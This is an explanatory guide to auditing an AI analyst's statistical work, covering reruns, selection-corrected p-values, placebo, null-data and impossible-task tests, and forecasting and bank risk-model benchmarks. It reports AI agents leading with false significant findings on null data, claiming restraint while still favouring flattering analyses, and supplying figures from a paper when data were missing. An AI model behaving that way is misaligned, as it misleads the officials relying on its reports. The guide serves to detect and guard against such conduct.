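The official should settle the question before giving any AI analyst the wage records. The plan should name the people to include, the outcome, the comparison group and the rule for turning estimates into a decision. The rule matters because Claude Code's verdicts no longer followed from its estimates when it dropped one. For the training programme, a natural rule is that the yearly gain must exceed $860, since five years of that gain would repay the $4,300 cost.

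A dated plan is weaker protection than it used to be. Researchers traditionally preregistered their plans before collecting data, so they couldn't try out an analysis first. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that a released language model is always available, so a researcher can run an analysis, look at the result and revise the analysis immediately. The labour office's wage records also already exist. The plan should therefore come from someone who hasn't seen any results.

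The next step is to run the analysis again with AI analysts that have no memory of the first report, using a prompt that expresses no hope or suspicion. Cui and Alexander recommend using models from at least two providers. Miao and colleagues report a price of about $1.68 for a run that tries 100 specifications, so 40 such runs would cost less than $70. The official should then collect every estimate that passes an audit, instead of counting the AI analysts' verdicts.

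Suppose the 40 estimates run from $300 to $2,400 and 28 of them are above $860. That 70% share is not the probability that the programme pays for itself, as Jessica (2026) explains in *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*. Specifications are not random draws, so the share above $860 depends on which ones somebody included. Ten more runs with minor variations on a favourable specification would raise the share without adding any evidence. When Jessica asked Claude Code for a multiverse analysis of an old experiment, its summary made the same mistake of treating the share of specifications as a probability.

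The spread shows which choices matter. If all 12 low estimates come from runs that excluded people who had moved away, the official can find out whether excluding them is right. If all 40 estimates had been above $860, the choice between those specifications wouldn't affect the decision, and the official could spend the remaining time on something else.

The spread also shows whether the original report was unusual. Miao and colleagues propose a measure of this called the m-value:

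m = 2 × (share of defensible specifications with a result at least as far out as the reported one, on the same side)

If six of 200 specifications gave $1,912 or more, m would be 2 × 6 ÷ 200, or 0.06. When Miao and colleagues applied the measure to the human immigration analyses, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if specifications were chosen at random. Among statistically significant results, the share was 40% for the human analyses and 16.7% for the AI analyses. This suggests selective reporting, but a low m-value can't prove it. If most AI analysts used a poor comparison group and one human team found a better one, the human team's result would look extreme even though its analysis was better.

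Another method tests the AI analyst itself. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, take advantage of the fact that a program, unlike a person, can start again with no memory. They rerun the agent on many random portions of the data and also run its original analysis on each portion. They can then see whether the agent chooses that analysis more often when it gives a favourable p-value. The correction follows from Bayes's theorem:

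corrected p-value = reported p-value × (how often the agent chooses the analysis when it looks favourable ÷ how often it chooses the analysis overall)

If an agent is twice as likely to choose an analysis when it looks favourable, the method corrects a p-value of 0.03 to 0.06. On a well-known dataset about minimum wages, this ratio was nearly two for GPT-6.1-Sol, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same specification every time. In the immigration data, GPT-6-Luna wrote that it was restraining its search, but its ratio was still 2.42. Some agents tried to correct their own p-values for multiple testing, but this didn't solve the problem because they chose which tests to count after looking at the data. The method requires many reruns, and it assumes that nobody rewrote the prompt after seeing a result.

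A simpler safeguard is to hold back some of the data. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) combines a log of everything the agents tried with a final out-of-sample test. The labour office could give the AI analyst a random half of its records, let it settle on one specification, and then run that specification once on the other half. An effect that came from a lucky choice of specification would probably shrink or vanish. The interval would be wider, though, because each half contains fewer people.

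### When the reruns agree on a mistake

Forty AI analysts can agree on a mistake, just as seven agents misread the same forecasting question in the spreadsheet tests. Copies of one model learned from the same text, and models from different companies learned from much of it too. Bertran and colleagues warn that AI analysts may share blind spots and overlook considerations that a specialist would raise. Tests on data with a known answer can help separate a shared mistake from agreement that the data justify.

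A list of choices can also leave out the one that matters. Bertran and colleagues sorted the AI analysts' decisions into 21 categories fixed in advance. In one part of the red-card data, covering 207 runs, a third of the 1,120 extracted decisions fitted none of the categories. Balaji and colleagues therefore built their own list from the AI analysts' code. They found 17 choices that came up in many runs and differed substantially between them. The choice that most affected the verdict was how to calculate standard errors, which can decide whether a result counts as significant without changing the estimate. They also found that between 7% and 9% of decisions appeared in the code but not in the written report, so a list compiled from reports alone would have missed them.

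Even a complete list of what the AI analysts did leaves out any option that none of them considered. The 40 reruns of the training analysis might use different age limits, control variables and standard errors, but all compare the trainees with the same untrained workers because those are the workers in the file. If that comparison is wrong, all 40 estimates will be wrong by about the same amount.

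## Testing the analyst on data whose answer is known

Further reruns won't expose a mistake that all forty analyses share. The labour office can learn more by giving the AI analyst a different problem whose correct answer the office already knows. This is called a known-answer test, and it has three forms. The tester can supply null data, which is built to lack the effect being looked for, and count how often the analyst reports the effect anyway. The tester can take a randomized experiment, hide its control group, and see whether the analyst still arrives at the experiment's result. Or the tester can set a task that can't be done with the supplied files and see whether the analyst says so.

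### Recovering the result of an experiment

The best-known test against an experiment also concerns job training. In the 1970s, the National Supported Work programme provided up to a year of training to Americans with very poor job prospects, such as mothers on welfare, former offenders and people who had dropped out of school. Its evaluators randomly assigned about half of roughly 6,600 people to a control group and followed everyone. Because chance decided who got the training, the difference in later earnings between the two groups is a fair estimate of its effect. In the samples that the economist Robert LaLonde used, the gain was about $851 a year for women and $886 for men.

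In *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data* (1986), LaLonde tested whether the econometric methods of the time could recover the experiment's estimates without using its control group. He instead compared the trainees with workers from two national surveys, and with four smaller groups drawn from those surveys to resemble the trainees more closely. The men in the two surveys had earned about $14,000 and $19,000 on average in 1975, while the male trainees had earned about $3,000. Imbens and Xu (2024) review the study and reanalyse its data in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*.

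LaLonde fitted seven regression models, including difference-in-differences. With the real control group, all seven gave similar answers. With the survey workers, the estimates varied widely and were often large and negative, implying that training had greatly reduced people's earnings. Their standard errors were modest, so the wrong answers looked precise, and measures of model fit were little help in choosing between them. A more elaborate two-step method, which also modelled who joined the programme, came somewhat closer to the experimental result but still produced a wide range of imprecise estimates.

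Some of the seven models allowed for the "Ashenfelter dip", a temporary fall in earnings before people enter training. The lost jobs in the labour office's case are an example. An analyst can therefore adjust for this problem and still get the wrong answer.

### The dispute over LaLonde's data

In 1999, Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reached almost the opposite conclusion from part of the same data. They kept only the men whose 1974 earnings they could establish, which left 185 of LaLonde's 297 male trainees. The experimental estimate of the gain for these men was $1,794. Dehejia and Wahba then estimated each person's propensity score, the probability that someone with that age, schooling and earnings history would be in the programme. They compared trainees only with survey workers who had similar scores, and their estimates came close to $1,794. Jeffrey Smith and Petra Todd later found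 that this success didn't extend to LaLonde's original sample of men.

Imbens and Xu reanalysed the data on the 185 trainees with nine adjustment methods, from ordinary regression to machine learning. Without adjustment, the trainees earned $8,497 less than the workers in the first survey. All nine methods turned this into a gain, and several came close to the experimental figure, so here the extra modelling improved the answer. With the second survey, however, the nine estimates ranged from $4 to $2,420. When Imbens and Xu cut that sample down to people who resembled each other, the estimates moved closer together but all became negative, while the experimental figure for the remaining trainees was $306. The samples were by then too small to rule out chance as the reason for the difference, but the agreement between the methods did not show that they were right.

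Imbens and Xu also ran a placebo test, which looks for an effect where none is possible. They estimated the programme's effect on earnings in 1975, before the training began. The experimental data gave an estimate close to zero, as they should. With either survey as the comparison group, every method found a large negative "effect", so the trainees differed from the survey workers in ways that the remaining variables didn't capture. Adding 1975 earnings to the main analysis may have removed some of that difference, but nobody can tell how much without the experiment.

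The first survey failed this test even though it had led to nearly the right answer. Imbens and Xu warn that its match with the experiment may have given researchers false confidence in modern methods. Their estimates for different types of trainee ranged from a loss of $236 to a gain of $3,817 in the experiment, but from a loss of $5,667 to a gain of $7,102 with the first survey. The survey's average was nearly right partly because large errors in both directions cancelled.

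A placebo test needs no experiment, so the labour office can run one on its own records. It can ask the AI analyst to estimate the course's effect on wages in a year before anyone enrolled. An estimate far from zero would mean that the trainees and the untrained workers already differed. Using several earlier years makes the test stronger. Imbens and Xu describe a study of Massachusetts lottery players that had data on six years of earnings before the draw and passed its placebo tests convincingly.

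### Five thousand variables

LaLonde's comparison groups came from different surveys and had only a handful of variables, so the methods might have worked with better data. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, tested this with 663 advertising experiments on Facebook. In each experiment, the platform withheld the advert from a randomly chosen control group. The researchers set that group aside and compared people who had seen the advert with eligible people who hadn't. They had more than 5,000 variables about each user, and the median experiment covered about 7.3 million users.

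They tried two methods. Stratified matching groups users by propensity score, the estimated probability that they would see the advert, and compares those who saw it with those who didn't within each group. Double machine learning predicts both who will see the advert and who will buy, then measures how the errors in the two predictions are related. The table gives the median lift, the percentage by which the advert increased each outcome.

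| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Stratified matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

The more sophisticated method did much better than the simpler one, but still overstated the median effect on final steps nearly fivefold. Gordon and colleagues attribute this more to the data than to the models. Facebook runs an auction each time it can show an advert, and favours people who seem likely to respond. Many of these people would have bought the product anyway. The platform doesn't keep all the details of each auction, so even 5,000 variables can't fully account for who saw the advert.

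Neither LaLonde nor Gordon and colleagues tested AI analysts, but an official could use the same design to do so. If the analyst failed, the official couldn't tell from that alone whether the analyst or the data was at fault, so the official should also run the analyst with the real control group included. Any competent method ought to succeed there, as all seven of LaLonde's did. When the control group is missing, an analyst that warns that the comparison can't support a conclusion has done better than one that gets close to the right number by chance.

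### Asking for a finding where there is none

Gunsilius and colleagues, who devised the method of correcting an agent's p-value by rerunning the agent, also tested agents on simulated data. They generated 100 randomized trials of an imaginary employment programme, each with 2,000 participants. Each trial recorded nine outcomes, such as earnings, debt and self-rated health, after six and twelve months, and the programme affected none of them. The agents could choose the outcome, the follow-up date, the group of participants and the control variables. In the prompt, the researchers told the agent that the team needed "one compelling, defensible finding to motivate its next study", and asked it to discuss the alternatives it had considered.

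An analyst that ran a single planned test on each trial would find a p-value below 0.05 in about five of the 100. The four agents did so in 54% to 98% of their usable reports:

| Agent | Reports that led with a significant finding | Of these, openings with no concrete reason for doubt | Tests the agent said it had run (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 97 of 99 | 85% | 90 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88 of 100 | 70% | 312 |
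| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74 of 100 | 31% | 342 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 of 97 | 35% | 378 |

The agents differed even more in how they presented these findings. In 65% of Sonnet's significant reports and 54% of Opus's, the opening said that the finding failed, for example because it was consistent with chance. Luna's did so in 1%. Combining the columns, about 83% of all of Luna's reports opened with a false finding and no concrete warning, compared with about 62% for Sol, 23% for Sonnet and 19% for Opus. An official who read the opening paragraph would therefore be misled much less often by the Claude models. These warnings wouldn't help someone who copied only the headline p-value into a memo, because no agent ever submitted a corrected p-value as its main result.

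The analyses themselves were sound. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran the agents' saved programs on new trials with no effect, the results were significant 4.1% to 5.9% of the time, about as often as expected by chance. The false findings came from choosing an analysis after seeing the results, so a reviewer who read only the final code would have found nothing wrong.

Simulated data can be unrealistically tidy, so the researchers repeated the test with Luna on data from three published studies. For two studies, they shuffled the labels showing who had received the treatment. For the third, they invented a treatment that nobody had received. Luna reported a significant effect in 97% of these 102 datasets.

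The labour office could make null data in the same way, by shuffling who counts as trained. But shuffling also makes the two groups alike on average, so it removes any bias from the choice of comparison group. It would reveal an analyst that hunts for significant results, but not one that compares trainees with the wrong people. The placebo test on earlier wages keeps the real groups and can reveal both faults.

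### Deriving the selection multiplier

Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction that relies on rerunning the agent on random subsamples of the data and recording how often it chooses its original analysis again. A subsample is favourable if the original analysis gives a p-value on it that is no higher than the reported p-value.

Bayes's theorem turns these frequencies into a correction. Suppose there is no effect, and let S stand for the agent selecting this analysis. A p-value should give the chance of a result this favourable, and here it should count only the occasions on which the agent would have selected the analysis:

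P(p ≤ u | S) = P(p ≤ u) × P(S | p ≤ u) ÷ P(S)

When there is no effect, a valid p-value is at or below u in a share u of datasets, so P(p ≤ u) is simply u. The rest of the right-hand side is the selection multiplier:

λ = P(S | p ≤ u) ÷ P(S)

The corrected p-value is therefore λ × u. If λ is 1, the results didn't influence the choice and the p-value doesn't change. With a reported p-value of 0.03 and a λ of 2.42, the corrected value is 0.0726, which is no longer below 0.05.

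The multiplier of 2.42 comes from Luna's analysis of the immigration data, where the agent chose its original analysis again in 79 of 500 favourable subsamples and 32 of 500 others. The correction raised the reported p-value from 0.0123 to only about 0.03, so the result stayed significant. The multiplier depends on the agent, the prompt, the data and the p-value, so an official can't apply one report's multiplier to another report.

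On the simulated trials, the median multiplier was 19 among the cases where the researchers could estimate it. At that multiplier, a reported p-value of 0.01 would become 0.19. In 19 of the 99 trials, they had no estimate because the agent never chose its original analysis again, so they counted the result as not significant. The correction took 640 reruns for each analysis and cut Luna's rate of false findings from 98% to 5.1%, close to the intended 5%.

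The correction also misses some real effects. When Gunsilius and colleagues let the programme raise employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test chosen in advance detected the effect in 79% of trials, while the corrected test (with 240 reruns) detected an effect in about half. For an increase of 9.6 points, the figures were 99% and 88%. An office that already knows its question would do better to choose its analysis beforehand.

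### What the correction assumes

The method requires the agent to describe its own analysis truthfully and to recognize when two analyses are the same. Gunsilius and colleagues call this assumption "Trust your agent", though they had a stronger model check the matches in one application. The agent must also choose in much the same way on a small subsample as on the full data. This could fail if the agent can detect an effect in 2,000 records but not in 200. Finally, the p-value must have been valid before any selection, so the correction can't repair a bad comparison group.

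### How much depends on the request

All four agents were asked for a compelling finding, so the results don't show how often they would report false findings under a neutral request. Other experiments in the paper suggest that the details of a request matter a lot. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the earlier study in which AI analysts with opposing beliefs about immigration reached opposing results. They found the same pattern with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model used in the earlier study. The pattern did not appear with Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna, neither of which produced any significant results in the direction of its assigned belief. But when the prompt asked for a compelling finding, GPT-6-Luna reported a false one in 97 of 99 trials.

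Sonnet 5.5 was also inconsistent between tasks. When the prompt asked for the most statistically compelling finding in data about minimum wages and restaurant jobs, Sonnet declined to lead with it in 97% of reruns. In one report, it wrote that picking the smallest p-value from about 30 attempts would overstate the evidence. On the simulated trials, however, it led with a significant result 74% of the time. An official should therefore test the AI analyst with the same wording, tools and kind of data as in the real job, because a good result under a different prompt may not carry over.

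### Tasks that cannot be completed

An analyst can also fail by supplying an answer that the data don't contain. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the data and code behind 54 published papers and asked them to reproduce particular results. Ten of the 221 tasks were impossible because some of the necessary material was missing. For example, one task asked what proportion of the Americans in a study of cheating in online surveys had cheated, but only the study's German data were available. The correct answer was "No Data", which the instructions offered as an option.

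Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, got 93.4% of all the tasks right, and Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, got 62.1%. Much of the gap came from Codex failing to get old code to run, even though its prompt included extra help with this. The tasks covered only results that people had reproduced exactly in three separate attempts, so the scores are weak evidence of how either would do on papers with broken or incomplete files. Within that limit, Claude Code was very capable at rerunning an existing analysis.

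The researchers then added the published paper to the files. In a further version, they also told the agents to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that "most closely align" with the paper. Accuracy on the ten impossible tasks, averaged over three runs, was:

| Materials and prompt | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Data and code, neutral prompt | 100% | 100% |
| Published paper added, neutral prompt | 63.3% | 90% |
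| Published paper added, confirmatory prompt | 70% | 60% |

Claude Code's accuracy fell from 100% to 70% between the first and last rows, but the confirmatory prompt doesn't seem to be the reason. Its accuracy had already dropped to 63.3% when it had the paper without that prompt. Codex's accuracy fell from 90% to 60% with the paper present both times, so the prompt seems to have caused most of its decline. When the agents failed, they gave plausible figures drawn from the paper instead of reporting that the data were missing. These percentages are rough because there were only ten tasks, and both models have since been superseded.

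This did not show in the overall scores. Codex's accuracy across all 221 tasks rose to 74.1% under the confirmatory prompt because it gave up less often. An agent that solved every solvable task and invented an answer to every impossible one would score 95.5%. A tester should therefore report results on impossible tasks separately. The labour office could set an impossible task by leaving the cost records out of the files and asking for the cost per trainee, perhaps keeping last year's report in the folder to see whether the agent uses the old figure.

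### When the analyst has seen the answer

A known-answer test doesn't work if the analyst already knows the answer. Alizadeh and colleagues ran the same agents, Claude Code and Codex, on an older set of social science tasks that left the papers' titles and authors visible, and both scored 100%. With the identifying details removed, Claude Code scored 88.9% and Codex 76.5%. The agents may have recalled or inferred some of the original answers from the titles and author names alone.

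LaLonde's data are a poor test because they have been a standard teaching example for decades, so the answer, $1,794, is probably in a language model's training data. Disguising a dataset helps, though it isn't always enough. In 18.7% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 5.5 identified who wrote the minimum-wage study, and it still did so in 10.6% after Gunsilius and colleagues changed the variable names, years and places. Unpublished experiments and newly simulated data are safer.

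### Reading the result

Suppose the labour office gives its AI analyst 100 null datasets and the analyst reports an effect in ten of them. An honest analyst with a 5% error rate would average five, but chance makes the number vary. If the datasets are independent, the probability of exactly k false findings is:

C(100, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k datasets from 100. Adding this up for every k from 10 to 100 gives about 2.8%. Ten or more false findings would therefore be good evidence that the analyst's real error rate is above 5%. Eight or more would occur about 13% of the time and would prove little.

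Twenty datasets are enough to catch an extreme problem. An honest analyst with a 5% error rate would report false findings in four or more of them less than 2% of the time, while an analyst with a 50% error rate would almost certainly reach four. Smaller faults are harder to detect. An analyst with a 10% error rate, double what it should be, would report false findings in fewer than ten of 100 datasets almost half the time.

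An analyst could also pass by never finding anything, so some of the datasets should contain a real effect. Dividing the detection rate by the false positive rate gives the factor by which a significant result multiplies the odds that the effect is real. In the simulations by Gunsilius and colleagues, the test chosen in advance detected the smaller effect 79% of the time, and by design it gives a false positive 5% of the time, so the factor is about 16. Luna reported something significant in every trial with a real effect and in 98% of those without one. That gives a factor of 1.02, so under that prompt its significant results are almost no evidence of a real effect.

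### When the answer key is wrong

These calculations assume that the tester's answers are correct, and sometimes they aren't. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an audit in which experts regraded AI answers to physics benchmarks and sorted the apparent mistakes into three kinds. The model may be wrong. The grader may have rejected a correct answer, typically because a simple program didn't recognize an equivalent formula. Or the benchmark may be faulty, with a wrong solution, contradictory conditions or a missing assumption. Experts have to examine each case to tell which. They should also recheck some of the answers marked right, because an analyst that makes the same mistake as the answer key is marked right, and rechecking only the answers marked wrong can raise the score but never lower it.

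Experimental benchmarks have a different weakness, because each one is an estimate from a sample. The National Supported Work experiment gives a gain of $886 for LaLonde's men, $1,794 for Dehejia and Wahba's, and $306 for one of the groups that Imbens and Xu trimmed. An AI analyst that missed one of these figures by a few hundred dollars might be closer to the true effect than the benchmark, so the tester should compare the analyst's estimate with the experiment's whole confidence interval.

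## Comparing finance and forecasting models with simple ones on later outcomes

Besides its estimate of the course's effect, the training report contains a forecast that the $1,912 gain will last five years. A forecast needs no separate answer key, because it can be checked against what happened once the period it covers ends. The official can't wait that long, but can ask how well the same method would have predicted earlier years and whether it would have beaten a simple baseline, a plain method that a more elaborate one must beat to justify itself. Forecasters, banks and investors have made such comparisons for decades, and the elaborate methods have predicted better in some of them.

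### Why a closer fit can predict worse

Statisticians divide a forecast's expected squared error into three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far the forecasts would miss on average if the analyst refit the model on many new samples. Variance is how much the forecasts would differ between samples. Noise is the part of the outcome that no model can predict. Adding variables usually reduces bias because the model can fit the true pattern more closely, but it increases variance because the analyst must estimate more coefficients from the same data.

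Suppose two models forecast trainees' wages, and the noise in wages has a standard deviation of $3,000. The simple model's forecasts are $1,000 too low on average and vary between samples with a standard deviation of $500. The elaborate model's forecasts have no bias but vary between samples with a standard deviation of $1,500. The square root of the expected squared error is about $3,202 for the simple model and $3,354 for the elaborate one. If the same two models are fitted to four times as many records, the variation between samples halves. The error is then about $3,172 for the simple model and $3,092 for the elaborate one, so the elaborate model is more accurate.

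A model's fit to the data used to build it is a poor guide to this trade-off. Fit is usually measured by R², the share of the variation in the outcome that a regression accounts for. Suppose an analyst has 50 observations and 20 predictors that have nothing to do with the outcome. A regression with a constant and 49 such predictors would fit all 50 observations perfectly, and each predictor adds the same amount to R² on average, so the expected R² with 20 of them is 20/49, or about 0.41. On new cases, this regression does worse than predicting the average of the 50 outcomes every time. If the predictors are normally distributed, its expected squared error is 48/28, or about 1.7, times as large.

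*Simple versus complex forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2015) describes a 1983 study in which Peach and Webb estimated 150 regression models using variables drawn at random from a bank of economic statistics. The models' R² values and significance statistics were similar to those of established models in the economics literature.

### Ninety-seven comparisons

Green and Armstrong collected 97 comparisons of simple and complex forecasting methods from 32 papers. In 81 of them, the simple method was more accurate or about as accurate. Across the 25 papers that gave figures, complexity raised the error by 27% on average.

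| Type of method | Papers | Comparisons | Simple method better or similar | Extra error with complex methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | 4 | 4 | 4 | 28.2% |
| Extrapolating past values | 17 | 62 | 51 | 27.5% |
| Causal models | 8 | 23 | 19 | 25.3% |
| Combining forecasts | 3 | 8 | 7 | 23.9% |

The result depends on Green and Armstrong's unusual definition of simplicity. They call a method simple if the people who use its forecasts can understand it, however many variables it has and however much work went into it. One of the successful simple methods they cite is an election model that gives equal weight to 27 variables taken from other models. Its error was 48% lower than that of the typical model in that group. They also count averaging several forecasts as simple. The review is therefore evidence against methods that users can't follow, and some of it favours using more information.

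Green and Armstrong's choice of studies is also open to question. They searched by keyword, followed up references and asked other researchers for evidence in favour of complexity, which was a fair way to look for counterexamples. But most of the studies people sent fell outside the definition, because the senders took complexity to mean the number of variables. Green and Armstrong themselves also rated the methods, and the researchers who wrote one paper disagreed with their reading of its results. Green and Armstrong call their assessments crude, yet conclude that forecasting procedures should always be simple enough for users to understand.

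The 27% figure often comes from comparing a few well-chosen simple methods with the average complex one. In the first of the M competitions, a series of forecasting contests, the two simplest suitable methods had 34% less error than the complex methods on average. In the third, the advantage was about 1%. Green and Armstrong suggest that by then fewer people were entering the complex methods that had failed badly. The comparison is useful to an overseer who must choose an unfamiliar complex method and may well get an average one, but it doesn't show how the best complex methods perform.

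### Competitions that complex methods won

The review did not cover the next two M competitions. *The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) compared 61 methods on 100,000 series of numbers, such as sales or economic statistics. The winning method, by Slawek Smyl of Uber, combined a neural network with exponential smoothing, a weighted average of past values in which recent ones count most. According to the University of Nicosia's *The M competitions and their far reaching contributions*, Smyl's method was close to 10% more accurate than the benchmark, an average of standard statistical methods. All six entries that used only machine learning were less accurate than the benchmark.

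Forecasters often give a range that should contain the outcome 95% of the time, but these ranges are usually much too narrow. The two best M4 entries were the first methods known to the organizers whose ranges had about the right width, so here added complexity improved both accuracy and the estimates of uncertainty.

Entrants in the M5 forecasting competition, held in 2020, predicted 28 days of sales for 30,490 combinations of product and store at Walmart. *M5 accuracy competition* (2021), the organizers' account, reports that the winner's error was 22.4% lower than the best benchmark's, which came from exponential smoothing applied to each product. The winner, a student with little forecasting experience, built 220 machine-learning models and averaged six of them for each forecast. The top 50 teams all beat the benchmark by more than 14%.

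Most of the 5,507 teams did much worse. Only 415, or 7.5%, beat exponential smoothing, and more than half lost to a naive forecast that repeats the last observed value. Some teams had submitted better forecasts than the ones they chose for the final evaluation. If every team had chosen its best submission, 12.2% would have beaten exponential smoothing. Part of that difference is luck, since picking the best of many attempts in hindsight favors the lucky ones, but the organizers also suspect that teams chose poorly because their tests on past data were misleading.

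The division into bias, variance and noise helps explain why complex models beat simple ones in M5. The teams had more than five years of daily sales for thousands of related products, so one model could learn from all of them, which kept variance down. Averaging several models reduced it further. Prices, holidays and promotions added information that past sales lacked. The top 50 teams improved on the benchmark by 40% on average for Walmart's total sales, but by only 3% for individual products, where noise makes up most of the error.

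Kolassa (2021), in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, found that even the winning method beat exponential smoothing on only 58.5% of the individual series. Kolassa, who works at the software company SAP, adds that Walmart runs few promotions, which makes its sales unusually easy to predict with a simple method, so complex methods might have a larger advantage at other retailers.

A more accurate forecast may also leave the decision unchanged. Kolassa gives the example of a shop that sells three units of a product in a week, has none in stock, and can order only in packs of eight. A forecast of four is more accurate than a forecast of six, but the shop orders one pack either way. Of 929 products at one European retailer, only 168 could be ordered singly. For the labour office, a better wage forecast would be worth paying for only if it could change whether the programme is expected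 to break even.

A similar condition applies to choosing a separate method for each series, which takes more work than using one method for all. *Simple versus complex selection rules for forecasting many time series* (Fildes and Petropoulos, 2015) found that choosing separately worked best within groups of similar series, such as seasonal ones, and when the methods' relative performance was stable over time. If last year's best method is often this year's worst, the extra work mostly picks out methods that happened to be lucky.

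### Banks' risk models

Large banks use some of the most detailed forecasting models in finance to estimate value-at-risk, the loss that a bank's trading should exceed only with a stated probability. If the one-day value-at-risk at 99% is $10 million, the bank should lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in a hundred. Since a 1996 change to the international banking rules, regulators have let large banks use their own value-at-risk models to calculate how much capital they must hold against trading losses.

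Berkowitz and O'Brien (2001), in *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?*, obtained daily figures from six large US banks for January 1998 to March 2000. The banks' portfolios could depend on several thousand market prices and rates, and contain tens of thousands of positions. Berkowitz and O'Brien compared the banks' forecasts with a standard GARCH model, which used nothing but each bank's total daily profits and losses:

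tomorrow's variance = ω + θ × (today's surprise)² + φ × today's variance

Here a surprise is the difference between actual and predicted profit. The software estimates ω, θ and φ from past data. After a large surprise, the model predicts bigger swings. Its value-at-risk limit is the predicted profit minus 2.33 standard deviations, because a normally distributed outcome falls below that point 1% of the time.

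The banks' value-at-risk figures were too high on most days. At four of the six banks, the average figure was between 1.6 and more than three times the loss actually exceeded on 1% of days. But nearly all the breaches, when losses exceeded value-at-risk, came between August and October 1998, after Russia defaulted on its debt, and some were very large. In those months, the GARCH limits rose by 80% to 250% at four of the five banks that had breaches, while the banks' own limits changed by between −20% and +30%. Over the whole period, the GARCH model had about the right number of breaches. It required less capital on average, and its total and largest breaches were no worse than the banks'.

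The evidence in favor of the GARCH model is limited. Formal statistical tests showed little difference between the two approaches, and the GARCH forecasts for the first 165 days used data from those same days. The banks' reported profits also included fees that their models left out, which made the models look more conservative than they were.

O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, followed five large US banks from the early 2000s through the financial crisis. Over the full period, four of the five had a breach rate that did not differ significantly from 1%, but the banks had almost no breaches before June 2007 and far too many afterwards, often close together. GARCH models were more accurate in both periods. They also had too many breaches during the crisis, but fewer than the banks, and the breaches did not cluster.

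Three of the five banks used historical simulation, which applies each day's market movements from a past period to today's positions and takes the loss exceeded on 1% of those days. The banks used periods averaging about three years, so calm years still dominated the calculation after markets had changed. Tran and Tran, in *Value-at-risk and the global financial crisis*, also found that GARCH models beat the internal models of seven large international banks, and blamed the banks' choice of model.

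The banks' models represented positions in detail but handled changing volatility rather crudely, which is where they failed. The detail was still useful, because a bank can't use a GARCH model of total profits to identify which positions create the risk. O'Brien and Szerszen also found that the banks' figures predicted the size of the next day's profit or loss better than the benchmark models did, partly because GARCH estimates moved too much after single bad days. A bank could use the detailed model to find risky positions and the simple one to check whether the total limit is adjusting to current conditions.

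### Small errors in credit ratings

*The Economics of Structured Finance* (2009), by Joshua Coval, Jakub Jurek and Erik Stafford, explains a different weakness in structured finance, which turns pools of loans into new securities. An issuer pools loans and divides the right to their payments into layers. The bottom layer takes the first losses, and the top layer loses money only if many loans default. The top layer can therefore earn a high credit rating even when the loans are risky. The issuer can also pool layers from several such deals and divide them again.

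Suppose each loan has a 5% chance of default, and a security loses money only if two loans both default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is 0.05², or 1 in 400. If two of these securities are combined into another that loses money only when both do, its chance of a loss is 0.05⁴, or 1 in 160,000.

| What the modeller got wrong | One loan | First security | Second security |
|---|---|---|---|
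| Nothing | 1 in 20 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 160,000 |
| The default chance is 10%, not 5% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| All the loans default together or not at all | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |

Doubling the default chance doubles the risk of one loan but multiplies the risk of the second security by 16. If the loans all depend on the same housing market, a risk estimate that assumes they are independent could be wrong by a factor of thousands. Real deals contained many more loans and allowed for some correlation, so the errors were less extreme than in the last row. Coval, Jurek and Stafford showed that modest errors in default chances and correlations could still greatly change the risk of a highly rated security, especially after a second round of pooling.

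Each step of such a calculation can be correct, so an overseer would learn more by changing the inputs slightly and watching the result than by rechecking the multiplication. In the training report, the five-year return is proportional to the yearly gain, so a 10% error in the gain produces a 10% error in the return. That plain spreadsheet is safer in this respect than a model that multiplies its assumptions together several times.

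### How far people trusted the models

Banks and regulators relied on value-at-risk, which O'Brien and Szerszen describe as the principal measure of market risk for internal management, public reporting and capital rules. Investors also relied on ratings. Coval, Jurek and Stafford cite an estimate that about 60% of structured products had the top rating, AAA, compared with less than 1% of corporate bonds. In August 2007, Goldman Sachs's finance chief, David Viniar, told the *Financial Times* that the bank was seeing 25-standard-deviation moves several days in a row. Under a normal distribution, even one such move would not be expected in the life of the universe, so the model was wrong.

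A bank may rely on a number without believing it, though, because the rules require the bank to report it. Nobody in these studies asked risk managers how likely they thought a breach was. Before the crisis, the banks' limits were about twice as large as their actual 1% losses, which doesn't look like overconfidence.

There is better evidence that complexity can impress readers. Green and Armstrong describe an experiment by Kimmo Eriksson (2012), who showed 200 people with postgraduate degrees the abstracts of two published papers, one with an added sentence containing an equation from an unrelated paper. Readers tended to rate the research with the meaningless equation more highly, although Eriksson did not find the effect among those with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine. In an older case, a large firm had paid a lot for a model of how advertising affected its market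 share. None of the analysts Armstrong and a colleague interviewed could explain how the model worked, although the vendor had offered courses.

Complexity can also make people trust a model less. The economist James Tobin recalled that he and his colleagues on the US Council of Economic Advisers had little confidence in complex models of the economy because they couldn't understand them.

### The best of 45 worthless strategies

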